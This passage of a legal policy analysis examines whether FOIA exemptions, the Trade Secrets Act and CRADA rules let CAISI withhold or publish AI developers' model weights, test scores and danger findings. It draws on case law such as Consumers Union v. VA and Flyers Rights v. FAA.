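Harm may still matter because a 2016 amendment to FOIA lets an agency withhold an exempt record only if it foresees harm from disclosure or the law prohibits disclosure. The majority in *Argus Leader* did not discuss this rule, since the newspaper made its request before the amendment.

How the rule applies to Exemption 4 depends on which interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about records on a muscular dystrophy drug, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the relevant interests are the submitter's commercial and financial ones, so the agency must explain how release would damage them. If the exemption protected secrecy for its own sake, every release would do harm and the rule would add nothing. The required explanation comes close to the test that Breyer had proposed in dissent, though the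 agency won because the court found that it had shown enough harm.

If the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release of everything within Exemption 4, as the D.C. Circuit's rule implies, an agency never has to show harm to withhold that information. The amendment gives this reading some support, because it provides that the harm rule does not require agencies to release information that other law prohibits them from disclosing.

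The better of two good replies is that the amendment makes an exception for Exemption 3 by name and does not mention Exemption 4, which would be an odd way to write a rule that never applied to Exemption 4 either. The other reply is that FOIA authorizes any release it requires, so if it requires release whenever an agency foresees no harm, the Trade Secrets Act's prohibition no longer applies. This argument is circular because each statute gives way to the other, so the answer depends on which one a judge applies first.

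The courts have not resolved this question. Johnstone mentioned it in the workforce case but left it open because the reports were not commercial. When the pentobarbital case returned to the trial court in Washington, the judge considered foreseeable harm and found that the Bureau of Prisons had shown it, according to FOIA Advisor. A careful agency will probably keep offering evidence of harm in case it needs it.

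FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In CREW's case, the D.C. Circuit told the trial court to make an express finding on this point if it upheld any of the withholding. The bureau could not treat a whole contract as secret just because some of its terms might identify a supplier; it had to show which terms would do so, and how. Likewise, CAISI couldn't withhold an entire evaluation report just because one appendix described a model's design. The duty has limits, because details that look harmless can reveal a secret when someone combines them.

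An agency also usually cannot withhold information that is already officially public. According to Pillard, a requester who relies on earlier publication must point to the same information, because "similar information does not suffice". So a developer that publishes one cybersecurity score does not give up its claim that the others are confidential.

### The developer's own items in the test file

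The weights and design details (item a) are the easiest to classify. A secret training method is a process for making a product and results from substantial effort, so it qualifies as a trade secret. The weights probably qualify too, since the developer uses them to produce every answer it sells. Even if a judge regarded the weights as the product itself, they would still be commercial information that the developer keeps private, and giving them to rivals would obviously cause harm. The answer would change only if the developer published the weights, as some do.

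The airbag decision rules out, or nearly rules out, trade secret status for the developer's in-house scores (b). The scores are commercial, because the D.C. Circuit treats a company's data on its product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes" as commercial. Their confidentiality is more open to challenge. Developers commonly publish selected scores when they launch a model, so a requester could argue that they do not customarily keep such results private. The developer would answer that it never publishes scores for models still in development or for versions without safeguards, which are the kinds of scores it gave CAISI. Before launch, that answer is likely to succeed. After launch, CAISI would have to compare its file with what the developer has published and release whatever matches. CAISI might also find it harder to explain how the remaining scores could help a rival who can now test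 the model directly.

The name and the release date (f) again need separate treatment. In 2015 a trial judge in Washington allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure "could have a commercial or financial impact" on them, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. The appeals court in the pentobarbital case later rejected that reasoning. The argument that succeeded on remand, that a name reveals a sale, fits a developer poorly, because a company that lends CAISI a model has not sold it anything. If NIST has announced the agreement, the developer's name is not confidential anyway. Commercial information can include a forecast of future sales, and a planned release date is close to that. The date is exempt until the developer announces it, provided the company has kept it private.

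### Whether a danger finding is commercial

The finding that the model could break into a well-defended network (item e) is not a trade secret, for the same reason the airbag data weren't. Whether it is commercial is less clear, and no court seems to have decided that question for an AI model.

A requester would start with the pentobarbital case, arguing that the developer mainly fears a bad reaction from customers, journalists and legislators, and that this kind of harm cannot make information commercial. The finding contains no price, customer or sales figure. It may affect the model's sales, but the number of guards at Allied Universal affected that company's sales too. It also describes a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which the developer does not plan to sell. The clinical data in *Public Citizen* helped manufacturers obtain approval to market their products, whereas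 an American developer needs no such approval to release a model.

The developer has the better of this argument, at least in the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit itself lists descriptions of the goods and services a company sells as commercial information, and the D.C. Circuit has treated reports of safety problems the same way. Customers pay for skill at finding weaknesses in software, so a sentence about that skill describes the product fairly directly. A finding about chemical weapons looks less commercial because no developer advertises that ability, but the D.C. Circuit treated data on a medical device's side effects as commercial even though nobody sells side effects. The tested version's lack of safeguards helps the requester only a little, because customers will use the same underlying model.

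The requester has a better argument about where the finding came from. Exemption 4 covers only commercial information "obtained from a person", and a federal employee wrote the sentence in CAISI's file. In the earlier cases, the device makers wrote their own clinical reports and the utilities' consortium wrote its own safety reports.

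## Whether a score the government measured belongs to the developer

Exemption 4 information must come from a "person". FOIA uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of the word, which includes any individual, company or organization "other than an agency", meaning a federal agency. State governments, Native American tribes and agencies of foreign governments all count as persons, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. If CAISI's British counterpart shared its own scores for a model, those scores would therefore come from a person. Scores that CAISI's own staff measured seem not to come from a person, but courts have made an exception for government documents that would reveal what a company submitted.

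### Information that an agency generates

The D.C. Circuit stated the rule in Judge Spottswood Robinson's opinion in *Board of Trade v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1980). The commission was reviewing a plywood futures contract traded on the Chicago Board of Trade. It asked users of the contract to criticize it, and at least some answered on the understanding that the commission would not name them. The Board wanted to know who had complained, but the commission released the comments with the names removed, and the Board sued for the rest.

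The court sent the Exemption 4 question back to the trial judge, who had applied the wrong tests. It also read "obtained from a person" to limit the exemption to data "which have not been generated within the Government". That reading did not decide the case, because the traders' comments had come from outside the government, but other courts have followed it. In May 2026, in *Energy and Policy Institute v. TVA*, a dispute over the records of a federally owned power company, the Sixth Circuit drew the same distinction between information obtained from a person and information "generated by the agency".

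The judges rejected the Board's further argument that Exemption 4 protects only information about whoever supplied it, so the traders' comments could qualify even though they concerned the Board's business. Under this rule, the source of the information matters rather than its subject, so a developer can't claim a score merely because the score is about its model.

In 2010 the Second Circuit applied the rule to loans that the Federal Reserve had made to private banks. Bloomberg, the news company, had requested the borrowers' names and the amount, date and collateral of each loan. The court held that the Federal Reserve had not obtained these details from the banks, according to a Department of Justice summary. The court would probably have treated loan applications differently, but Bloomberg had not asked for them. A reader could infer things about a borrower from the loan terms, such as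 that it had asked for the money and accepted the conditions. The court did not think that was enough to show that the information came from the borrower, because the information did not exist until the Federal Reserve Banks decided to lend, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains. Likewise, a test score doesn't exist until CAISI runs the test.

### Government tests of private products

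The case closest to CAISI's work is more than 50 years old and involved NIST under its former name, the National Bureau of Standards. From 1955 the Veterans Administration (VA) tested hearing aids before buying them for veterans. Manufacturers that wanted to bid supplied free samples, and the VA paid the Bureau to test them. The VA used a formula to combine the measurements into one quality score for each model. It gave each manufacturer the measurements for its own products and published nothing. In 1967 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked for the measurements, the formula and the quality scores.

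In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), Judge Croake held that FOIA Exemption 4 did not cover any of the VA's hearing aid test results. The VA had obtained the hearing aids from outside the government, but its own staff and equipment had produced the data, at considerable public expense. He wrote that nobody would doubt the VA had to disclose the results if it had bought the samples, and he saw no reason why free samples should change that. Developers also lend CAISI their models without selling them.

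Croake nevertheless ordered the VA to release only the raw measurements. He believed a judge could let an agency withhold records that no exemption covered if releasing them would do significantly more harm than good. He thought buyers might misread the quality scores as recommendations, and manufacturers who knew the formula might design hearing aids to do well on the test. Consumers Union appealed, arguing that judges had no such discretion, but the VA changed its policy and released everything before the appeals court ruled. The government's lawyer then conceded that no exemption covered the test results, and the court dismissed the appeal as moot, as Anderson recounted in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Veterans Administration* (1971). Three years later a Bureau report, Burnett and Bassin's *Acoustical Performance of a Group of Hearing Aids* (1974), listed measurements by maker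 and model. According to NIST, the VA also passed results to private clinicians "and thus to the public".

A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but Robinson cited this one as authority in *Board of Trade*, and the Justice Department's guide still lists it. A developer would point out that many of the hearing aids were already on the market, so a rival could buy one and measure it. Nobody outside the company can buy an unreleased AI model with its safeguards removed. But Croake's reading of "obtained from a person" depended on who had done the work, not on whether a rival could buy the product.

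The guide also cites a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion, Judge Tashima's opinion in *Lion Raisins Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2004). Federal inspectors took samples from raisin packers' processing lines and recorded the fruit's weight, color, size, sugar content and moisture. Lion, a large California packer under criminal investigation for allegedly falsifying inspection papers, asked for the inspectors' sheets on six competitors. The Ninth Circuit let the department withhold them. The guide treats this as a ruling that government observations can be "obtained from a person", but the judges considered only competitive harm and never discussed those words. The sheets showed which type of raisin a rival was packing and at what hours, so Lion could have estimated the rival's sales and undercut its prices. The rival already knew those facts about its own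 business, whereas a developer may not know how its model will do on CAISI's test until CAISI runs it.

### Government documents that reveal a company's secrets

An agency can't make a company's secret public simply by copying it into a government report. In *Gulf & Western Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1979), a military contractor sought a government audit of another company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the deletion of figures such as the audited company's actual cost per unit. The deletions covered information that company had supplied and anything from which a reader could extrapolate it.

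Later courts had trouble deciding how much work an agency must do before a result becomes its own. The Justice Department's guide collects cases on both sides. One court protected a ratio that the Labor Department had calculated from employers' figures. Another protected federal research on a mineral deposit because it "piggyback[ed]" on a company's data and was not truly independent. But a judge in Washington refused to protect an audit of a hospital's Medicare billing, because the auditors had analyzed the hospital's information and not just summarized it. Two later trial court decisions in Washington made roughly the same distinction. If courts had kept to it, it would have favored publishing CAISI's scores, because marking a model's answers is analysis.

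The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2023 in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in an opinion by Judge David Tatel. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed a few minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crashed in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane and spent 20 months reviewing the crashes. It linked most of the causes to flight-control software. Boeing had assured the agency that the software would switch on only in one unusual maneuver, although a Boeing employee had discovered that it could switch on in ordinary flight. The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and revised the manuals.

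During the review, the passengers' group FlyersRights and its president, Paul Hudson, requested the documents the FAA was relying on. The agency found more than 100 and released some, but withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4. FlyersRights wanted outside experts to be able to check the FAA's decision, and six aviation safety specialists supported its appeal. Before the hearing, FlyersRights warned in *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* that access to safety and health data at every federal agency was at stake.

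The group cited promises of transparency against Boeing's claim to confidentiality. The head of the FAA had told a House committee that "transparency, open and honest communication" would help restore trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Neither man had mentioned these documents, and an FAA order forbade the agency to release applicants' proprietary data without their written permission, so Boeing had good reason to expect the documents to stay confidential.

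FlyersRights' next argument matters most for AI tests. Four of the documents contained comments that FAA staff had written about Boeing's submissions. The group argued that the FAA had not obtained these comments from Boeing, and that its staff had analyzed the company's information rather than merely repeating it. Tatel replied that the distinction between summary and analysis appears "nowhere in the statute". The exemption applied because an FAA official had sworn that the comments would reveal proprietary information Boeing had supplied. Tatel added that an agency can sometimes publish its analysis without revealing the company's information, and that the exemption does not cover the analysis in those cases.

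The FAA had released two of the four documents with redactions and withheld the other two in full. The judges accepted the full withholding because the agency had explained that its comments in those two documents would reveal Boeing's technical data and methods. They noted that an agency can often release at least part of its own comments. They also rejected an argument that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become secret law, since the methods bound nobody else, and FlyersRights lost on every point.

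After this decision, CAISI can't make a score public just by calling it analysis. But a developer that wants the score withheld, or an agency that agrees, has to identify the confidential information the developer supplied and explain how the score would reveal it. That was fairly easy in Boeing's case because FAA staff were commenting on documents Boeing had written, whereas a cybersecurity score isn't about anything the developer wrote.

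### Whether a score reveals what the developer supplied

A requester would argue that the score is new information, because government staff chose the questions, ran the test and marked the answers. A rival who learns that a model solved 71 percent of the tasks can't work out the model's weights or training method from that score, whereas a competitor might work out a contractor's costs from an audit. The requester could also argue that the score isn't confidential in the sense *Argus Leader* requires, because a developer can hardly have kept private a number it didn't have.

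The developer would first argue that a hearing aid is an object, while an AI model's weights are themselves information, and that it shared the model in confidence. When CAISI tests a model remotely, the developer's computers also generate every answer and send it to the government. On this view, the transcripts came from the developer, and a score only summarizes them, much as the Labor Department's ratio summarized employers' figures. The score also reveals how capable a secret product is, which the government could learn only because the developer gave it access.

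The argument about transcripts would have changed the result in the hearing-aid case, though it is stronger than it first looks. Those devices also produced a sound whenever a technician played one into them, and Croake did not treat the resulting data as supplied by the manufacturers. The argument about access has a similar weakness, because the Second Circuit held that the Federal Reserve had generated the information about a loan's terms even though it could set them only because a bank had applied. Access allowed CAISI to measure the score, but Exemption 4 requires the information itself to have come from the developer. The requester therefore has the better argument, though no appeals court seems to have considered a government test of a product that outsiders couldn't obtain.

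The developer has a stronger claim if it gave CAISI its own scores, as it did in the test file. Suppose it reported in confidence that the model solved 70 percent of a well-known set of hacking tasks, and CAISI ran the same set and got 71 percent. Publishing CAISI's score would show rivals roughly what the developer had reported. Under Tatel's reasoning, that might bring the score within the exemption, especially if the testers had used the company's figure to plan or check their own work. CAISI could reduce this risk by writing its own questions and recording its results before looking at the developer's. It should also be careful about hiring an outside firm to run the tests, because in 2001 a trial judge in Colorado held that information an outside organization compiles at an agency's direction can still come from a "person".

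A company has a much easier case for confidentiality when it reports on its own product. In 2026 a federal judge in Washington let the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withhold crash narratives and hardware and software version data from safety records on Tesla vehicles, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*. But the agency had not shown that disclosing the conditions in which Tesla's driving system is designed to operate would cause harm.

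### The Trade Secrets Act and government examinations

Even if Exemption 4 doesn't cover a score, the Trade Secrets Act might, because it also covers what officials learn from their own "examination or investigation." Suppose a revenue officer went through a firm's books and worked out its profit. The Act lists profits among its protected subjects, and it would be strange if he could publish the figure just because he calculated it himself. So the requester's best argument under Exemption 4, that federal staff produced the score, may not help an official under the Act.

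The fallback argument for publication would be that a score describes a product, not how the company runs its business. The developer could answer that the Trade Secrets Act's list of protected subjects also includes "apparatus". Congress wrote the list with factories in mind, but a model that a company runs to serve its customers is arguably part of its apparatus.

The hearing-aid decision is the only one found for this report that applies the Act to government tests of private products. Croake held that the Act did not cover the results, because they were data "available to any persons with the resources and facilities" to repeat the tests. That reasoning would protect an official who published scores for a model already on sale, but not one who published scores for an unreleased model. Croake decided the case ten years before *Chrysler* and expressly left aside the conflict between FOIA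 and the Act.

The D.C. Circuit has not settled whether the Trade Secrets Act covers more information than FOIA Exemption 4, so CAISI would be safer releasing a score in response to a FOIA request than publishing it without one.

### The disputed items in the test file

If CAISI wrote the test questions and methods (item d), Exemption 4 almost certainly does not cover them, apart from any passages that reveal how a developer's safeguards work. CAISI would need another reason to withhold the rest, and Exemption 5 is doubtful. Croake held that it did not cover the VA's scoring formula, because a formula is not a recommendation. The Supreme Court has since read the exemption to protect some of the government's own commercial information, but that case concerned information generated in awarding contracts. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, the Internal Revenue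 Service relied on an exemption for law enforcement techniques in a dispute over records describing its AI models, but CAISI would have trouble doing the same because it is not a law enforcement agency. For questions about weapons, classification is probably the strongest reason to refuse.

The scores the government measured (c) are probably outside Exemption 4, provided CAISI used its own questions and did not build on the developer's results. If CAISI repeated a test whose score the developer had already supplied, it is unclear whether the exemption applies. The model's individual answers need separate review because some might reveal its hidden instructions or other design details. Once the model is on sale, scores for the public version are very likely outside both the exemption and the Trade Secrets Act. Before the model is on sale, it is uncertain whether the Act covers its scores.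 These estimates also assume that CAISI has not used a separate statute that lets federal laboratories protect some results of joint research.

The danger finding (e) is somewhat more likely than the scores to fall outside Exemption 4, because one sentence about what a model can do reveals less than a table of results. The finding would be exempt if it rested mainly on something the developer had told CAISI in confidence. CAISI would also have to remove the name of an unannounced model, since a company's information still belongs to the company when it appears in a government document. The Trade Secrets Act is the greater obstacle to publishing the finding before launch, because Croake's reason for not applying the Act covers only products that outsiders can test.

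## What access agreements promise developers

If CAISI tests a model under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a joint project between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, a federal statute lets CAISI keep its own scores secret as though the developer had supplied them. Under any other kind of agreement, the developer can rely only on general laws and whatever CAISI has promised it in writing.

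### The CRADA statute

Congress authorized CRADAs in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* now defines them broadly as agreements, other than purchasing contracts, in which a laboratory and a partner both contribute to "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. The laboratory contributes staff, facilities, equipment or other resources, but no money. The partner contributes its own resources, which may include money.

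Subsection (c)(7)(A) forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, as Exemption 4 defines them, that the laboratory obtained from its partner through the joint work. The ban has no time limit. It also has no exception for disclosures "authorized by law", so CAISI could not avoid it by adopting a regulation, as it might with the Trade Secrets Act. The ban carries no criminal penalty of its own, but the Act, which does, would usually apply to the same information.

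In the test file, part (A) would cover the weights, the in-house scores and an unannounced release date, because the developer supplied all of them. It would not cover a score that CAISI measured, unless the score revealed something the developer had supplied.

Part (B) lets the laboratory's director protect, for up to five years, any result of the joint research that would be a trade secret or confidential commercial information "if the information had been obtained from a non-Federal party" to the agreement. A developer's claim to a government score usually fails under Exemption 4 because the government did not obtain the score from anyone. Under Part (B), the director assesses the score as if it had come from a non-Federal party.

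Suppose CAISI finds that the model solves 71 percent of a set of hacking tasks that its own staff wrote. Under part (B), the director treats that score as if the developer had measured it and handed it over. The score is probably commercial, because it describes a product the developer means to sell. It is probably also confidential, because developers seldom publish scores for unreleased models without safeguards. The director may therefore withhold it, even though federal employees did all the work. The Veterans Administration could not do this when Consumers Union asked for its hearing-aid measurements in 1967, because the statute did not yet exist.

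The hypothetical changes only the source of the information, treating a result as if the developer had supplied it. Part (B) still does not cover a result that would not be commercial even if it came from the developer, or one that the developer has already published. The five years run from the day the laboratory develops the information, not from the model's release, but they are still likely to outlast the model's commercial life.

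A 2021 amendment allows protection for up to 30 years in total if the agency decides that the information could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization". Congress gave nuclear technology as its example. A capability finding fits this provision poorly because a test score is not a product to be brought to market.

Part (B) says that the director "may" protect results, which leaves the decision to her. Congress used stricter language elsewhere in the same section. When the government receives a license to use an invention from joint research, it "shall not publicly disclose" confidential information, including information that would be confidential if it had come from outside the government. So a laboratory that relies on part (B) to withhold a score is making a policy choice that the law permits. Withholding becomes an obligation only if the laboratory has promised its partner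 to use the power.

### Whether the CRADA statute overrides FOIA

To refuse a FOIA request under the CRADA statute, an agency must show that the statute qualifies under Exemption 3. That exemption allows agencies to withhold information under another secrecy law if the law leaves them no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding or refers to particular types of matters. There is little case law on the CRADA statute, but its text fits the exemption well.

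Part (A) leaves the laboratory no discretion and covers only the confidential information of research partners. It is far narrower than the Trade Secrets Act, which the D.C. Circuit found too "oceanic" to qualify under Exemption 3. An agency that relied on part (A) would not have to explain how release would hurt the developer, because FOIA's foreseeable-harm rule expressly excepts Exemption 3. Part (A) would therefore have a practical effect even if, as a requester could object, it only repeats Exemption 4.

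Part (B) does leave the director discretion, but it sets limits. The information must come from joint research and meet the hypothetical test, and it can stay secret for only a fixed time. Part (B) also expressly says that the protections may include exemption from the subchapter of the U.S. Code that contains FOIA. The requester's better argument is that part (B) has no effect until the director uses it. If CAISI cited it for the first time in court, a judge might well ask for evidence that anyone had decided to protect the score.

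The 30-year clause, enacted in 2021, is more doubtful because it does not expressly cite Exemption 3, as FOIA has required of any new secrecy law since 2009. The government would answer that the clause only lengthens a protection that Congress created earlier.

Using part (B) would also affect how the Trade Secrets Act applies. Once the director exempts a measured score from FOIA, the government no longer has a duty to release it on request, and it loses the legal authorization that came with that duty. An official who then published the score on her own initiative would have to rely on the argument that the Act does not cover government measurements.

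A whistleblower's protection would probably depend on which part covers the information she disclosed. Part (A) directly prohibits disclosure and is narrow enough to count as a specific prohibition, so a tester who gave a reporter the developer's own scores would probably lose her protection. Part (B) looks more like the law in Robert MacLean's case, which required an agency to write secrecy rules but did not itself forbid the disclosure. A tester who revealed CAISI's own finding of danger could cite the decision in that case, though she would still be at risk under the Trade Secrets Act.

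### NIST's consortium agreement

NIST has published one CRADA that concerns AI safety. In 2023 it invited companies, universities and nonprofits to join a research consortium attached to what was then the AI Safety Institute, and posted the agreement members had to sign.

The agreement protects members' proprietary information, but its definition of that information excludes work the government does independently. The exclusion is easy to apply to a survey of published research, or to a test that NIST designed and ran on a model anyone can buy. It is harder to apply to tests of a model that a member lent in confidence, because NIST could not have run them without the loan. The dispute resembles the one over "obtained from a person", except that the parties to the agreement could have settled this one by writing a clearer definition.

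The agreement also gives members shared rights in research results. This suits a consortium whose purpose is common methods of measurement, and it is hard to reconcile with letting one member keep a result to itself. A 30-day review period before publication gives members time to find their own secrets in a draft and object to including them, but this is weaker than a right to block publication.

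These terms are fairly favorable to publication, but they do not cover national security tests of specific models, which clause 4.6 leaves to separate agreements. A developer in the consortium could therefore have negotiated much stricter terms for those tests.

NIST has since widened the consortium and, in a notice of May 29, 2026, renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Under the notice, new participants must still sign a CRADA, though the 2023 clauses may have changed. NIST also told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, because it would not treat anything in them as proprietary. Such a specific advance warning would make it hard for a company to claim later that NIST had given it an assurance of privacy. CAISI could put a similar warning about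 test results in an access agreement, if a developer would sign it.

Another NIST agreement, the cybersecurity center's model *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, defines proprietary information to include data created under the agreement. If a developer's access agreement used that definition, CAISI's scores could count as proprietary as soon as staff recorded them.

A third agreement, NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, is the standard contract for ARIA, a NIST program that tests AI systems submitted by outside organizations. Unlike the first two, it describes the submitted chatbots as producing "non-proprietary responses". A developer that signed it could hardly argue later that the test transcripts were its trade secrets. But ARIA is for exploratory research, and the contract rules out tests for oversight or certification.

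### What is known of the developers' agreements

None of the access agreements between CAISI and the five developers appears to be public. Outsiders know about them only from announcements and remarks to the press.

The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which NIST called memoranda of understanding. NIST said they would allow joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and that the institute planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not say who would own the results, what the institute could publish or how long anything would stay confidential.

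Officials have since renegotiated both memoranda. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said the changes were meant to bring the agreements into line with the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say what the changes were. It announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at the same time. In the announcement, NIST said that the agreements supported information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products and a clear understanding of AI "in government". It did not mention informing the public.

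The Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website by May 11, six days after its release, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to CAISI's own site. The removal doesn't show that the agreements had changed.

Public information doesn't show whether these agreements are CRADAs. NIST's announcements don't call them that, but the statute covers "any agreement" that fits its definition, whatever it is called. An access agreement arguably fits because NIST is a federal laboratory that contributes staff and test methods, the developer contributes a model, and NIST described the 2024 memoranda as enabling collaborative research. A requester would argue that testing a finished product for danger is not a "research or development" project in the ordinary sense.

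There are also signs that the agreements are not CRADAs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the original memoranda as not legally binding, whereas a CRADA is normally a contract. CAISI also seems to use the term for a research and development agreement when it signs one. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that it signed a "collaborative research and development agreement" with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. NIST does not need a CRADA to test a model. The ARIA contract relies on the agency's general powers, which are in a different chapter of the U.S. Code, and neither part (A) nor part (B) would apply to a test under those powers.

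A CRADA would give a developer the strongest secrecy rules available short of classification. But under the same statute, a partner that keeps the rights to an invention its own employees made in the joint work normally grants the government a free license to use it. A company that lends a model for a few weeks may also not want its lawyers to spend months on patents.

The statute requires each agency to keep a record of all its CRADAs, so a FOIA request for NIST's record should show whether the developers are on it. NIST would find it hard to withhold the names of companies it has already announced as partners.

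The answer matters most for the items that CAISI produced itself:

| Item in the test file | If the agreement is not a CRADA | If it is a CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in-house scores and unannounced release date (a, b, f) | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act probably protect them | Part (A) also forbids disclosure |
| Measured scores (c) | Probably outside Exemption 4; the Act's coverage is uncertain before launch | The director may withhold them for up to five years |
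| Test questions and methods (d) | Little protection unless classified | The director may be able to withhold those developed in the joint work |
| Danger finding (e) | Probably outside Exemption 4; the Act is the main obstacle before launch | The director may withhold it for up to five years if it is commercial |

The entry for the test questions could help CAISI, which has its own reason to keep them from developers. But part (B) would not cover questions that CAISI wrote before the agreement or outside it, and those probably include any set used on several companies' models.

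The UK institute, which also tests models by consent, has been somewhat more open about its terms. In early 2024 it said in a description of its approach that it intended to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. The commitment to publish is loose, because the institute chooses which results to release and "sensitive" could cover almost anything. But the description treats publication as part of the arrangement, so a developer that read it before giving access could not easily claim to have expected the institute to publish nothing.

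### The executive order's nondisclosure requirements

The second voluntary track, which national security agencies run, has a public legal basis but secret terms. The basis is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(b)(ii) directs officials to design a framework for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. The framework is to include limits on how officials use the models, "nondisclosure requirements", and "appropriate" safeguards for security, confidentiality and intellectual property.

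The order therefore implies that the government will accept limits on what it discloses, but leaves those limits to be set in the framework. It does not specify whether they cover only what a developer provides or also what officials discover themselves. Section 3(a) allows the agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber abilities with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It neither provides for nor forbids sharing them with the public.

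The order also isn't a statute, so it can't serve as an Exemption 3 law or as the kind of "law" that *MacLean* requires before a whistleblower loses protection, though classified results fall under a separate exception. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose results leaked would have to sue under a contract or a statute rather than section 3(b)(ii).

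The framework would show what officials promised, but the government has refused to release it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that it was still not public, leaving it unclear even who had access to it. Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

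The government's October 30 reply listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, as classified, as protected by another statute and as privileged internal material. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. For those, the government also cited Exemption 4, saying the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

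The claim about customer lists is an ordinary use of Exemption 4, since a company supplied the lists and they are commercial information. The claims about the framework are harder to assess. Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies, so it would fit poorly if officials had given the finished document to the developers meant to follow it. The other statute the government cited is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, not the CRADA statute. This is weak evidence about CAISI's agreements, because the reply covered the Commerce Department's export control bureau but not NIST.

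### What breaking a promise would cost

Only Congress can create a FOIA exemption, so an agency cannot create one by promising secrecy. If someone requests a score that no exemption covers, CAISI has to release it whatever the access agreement says, and a competent agency lawyer would have written the agreement to allow for this. The promise therefore matters most when nobody has requested the score and CAISI is considering publishing it anyway.

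If CAISI published in breach of a binding agreement, the developer could seek damages in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. That court held the government liable for a similar breach in *Spectrum Sciences and Software v. United States* (2008), finding that the Air Force had broken a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information about a conveyor for assembling munitions.

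An AI developer would have a harder case. If the memoranda are not binding, as Jackson wrote of the 2024 versions, it has no contract claim, although it could still ask a court to block a planned release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act. If they are binding, it would have to prove the losses the disclosure caused. A company whose design goes to its competitors can point to the bids it then lost. If a developer loses customers after CAISI calls its model dangerous, the breach might be the cause, or the finding might be true and the customers would soon have learned of it anyway. A finding that the model is very good at breaking into networks might also attract some buyers.

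The loss of access would come sooner and probably do more harm. A developer that felt betrayed could decline to submit its next model, and the executive order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The developer could also keep participating but leave the safeguards switched on, stop sharing its in-house scores, or offer the model a day before launch instead of weeks. Any of these would make CAISI's tests worse, and CAISI would have no legal claim unless the agreement guaranteed a certain level of access. The other four developers would also notice, so one unauthorized publication could weaken tests of their models too.

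How serious this threat is depends on how voluntary the system is. Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. If so, a developer that withdrew might risk its launch, and officials could publish more than their agreements suggest without losing much access. But a developer under that pressure would have more reason to insist on strict secrecy terms before signing.

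CAISI could avoid most of these risks by negotiating in advance for the right to publish. An access agreement could let the office publish a one-sentence danger finding after giving the developer 30 days to identify any secrets in it, much as the consortium agreement does for research papers. The developer's consent would remove the contract problem and, for information the developer owns, most of the statutory problems. CAISI may already have such a clause with one or more of the five companies.

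## What has been published and withheld since 2024

The US institute has published full reports on two named American models that it tested before release, both in late 2024. According to NIST, it had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most of its work remains unpublished. Trade secret law explains some of the withholding, but much of it seems to be voluntary.

### Reports on American models

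The two reports covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British institute worked on both. Anthropic released its model on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. They published the o1 report 13 days after OpenAI released that model on December 5. Each report compared the new model with older ones on biology, hacking and software development, and the Claude report also covered attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The reports included scores. For example, o1 solved 45 percent of a public set of hacking challenges, and the best of the older models solved 35 percent.

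These are the same kind of information as item (c) in the test file, and neither developer seems to have objected. Both probably consented, in their August 2024 agreements or later, though the agreements are not public. Anthropic had announced on release day that the two institutes had tested its model. Publishing after release also removed most of the legal risk, because the model's existence was no longer a secret and anyone who paid for access could run the same public challenges on it.

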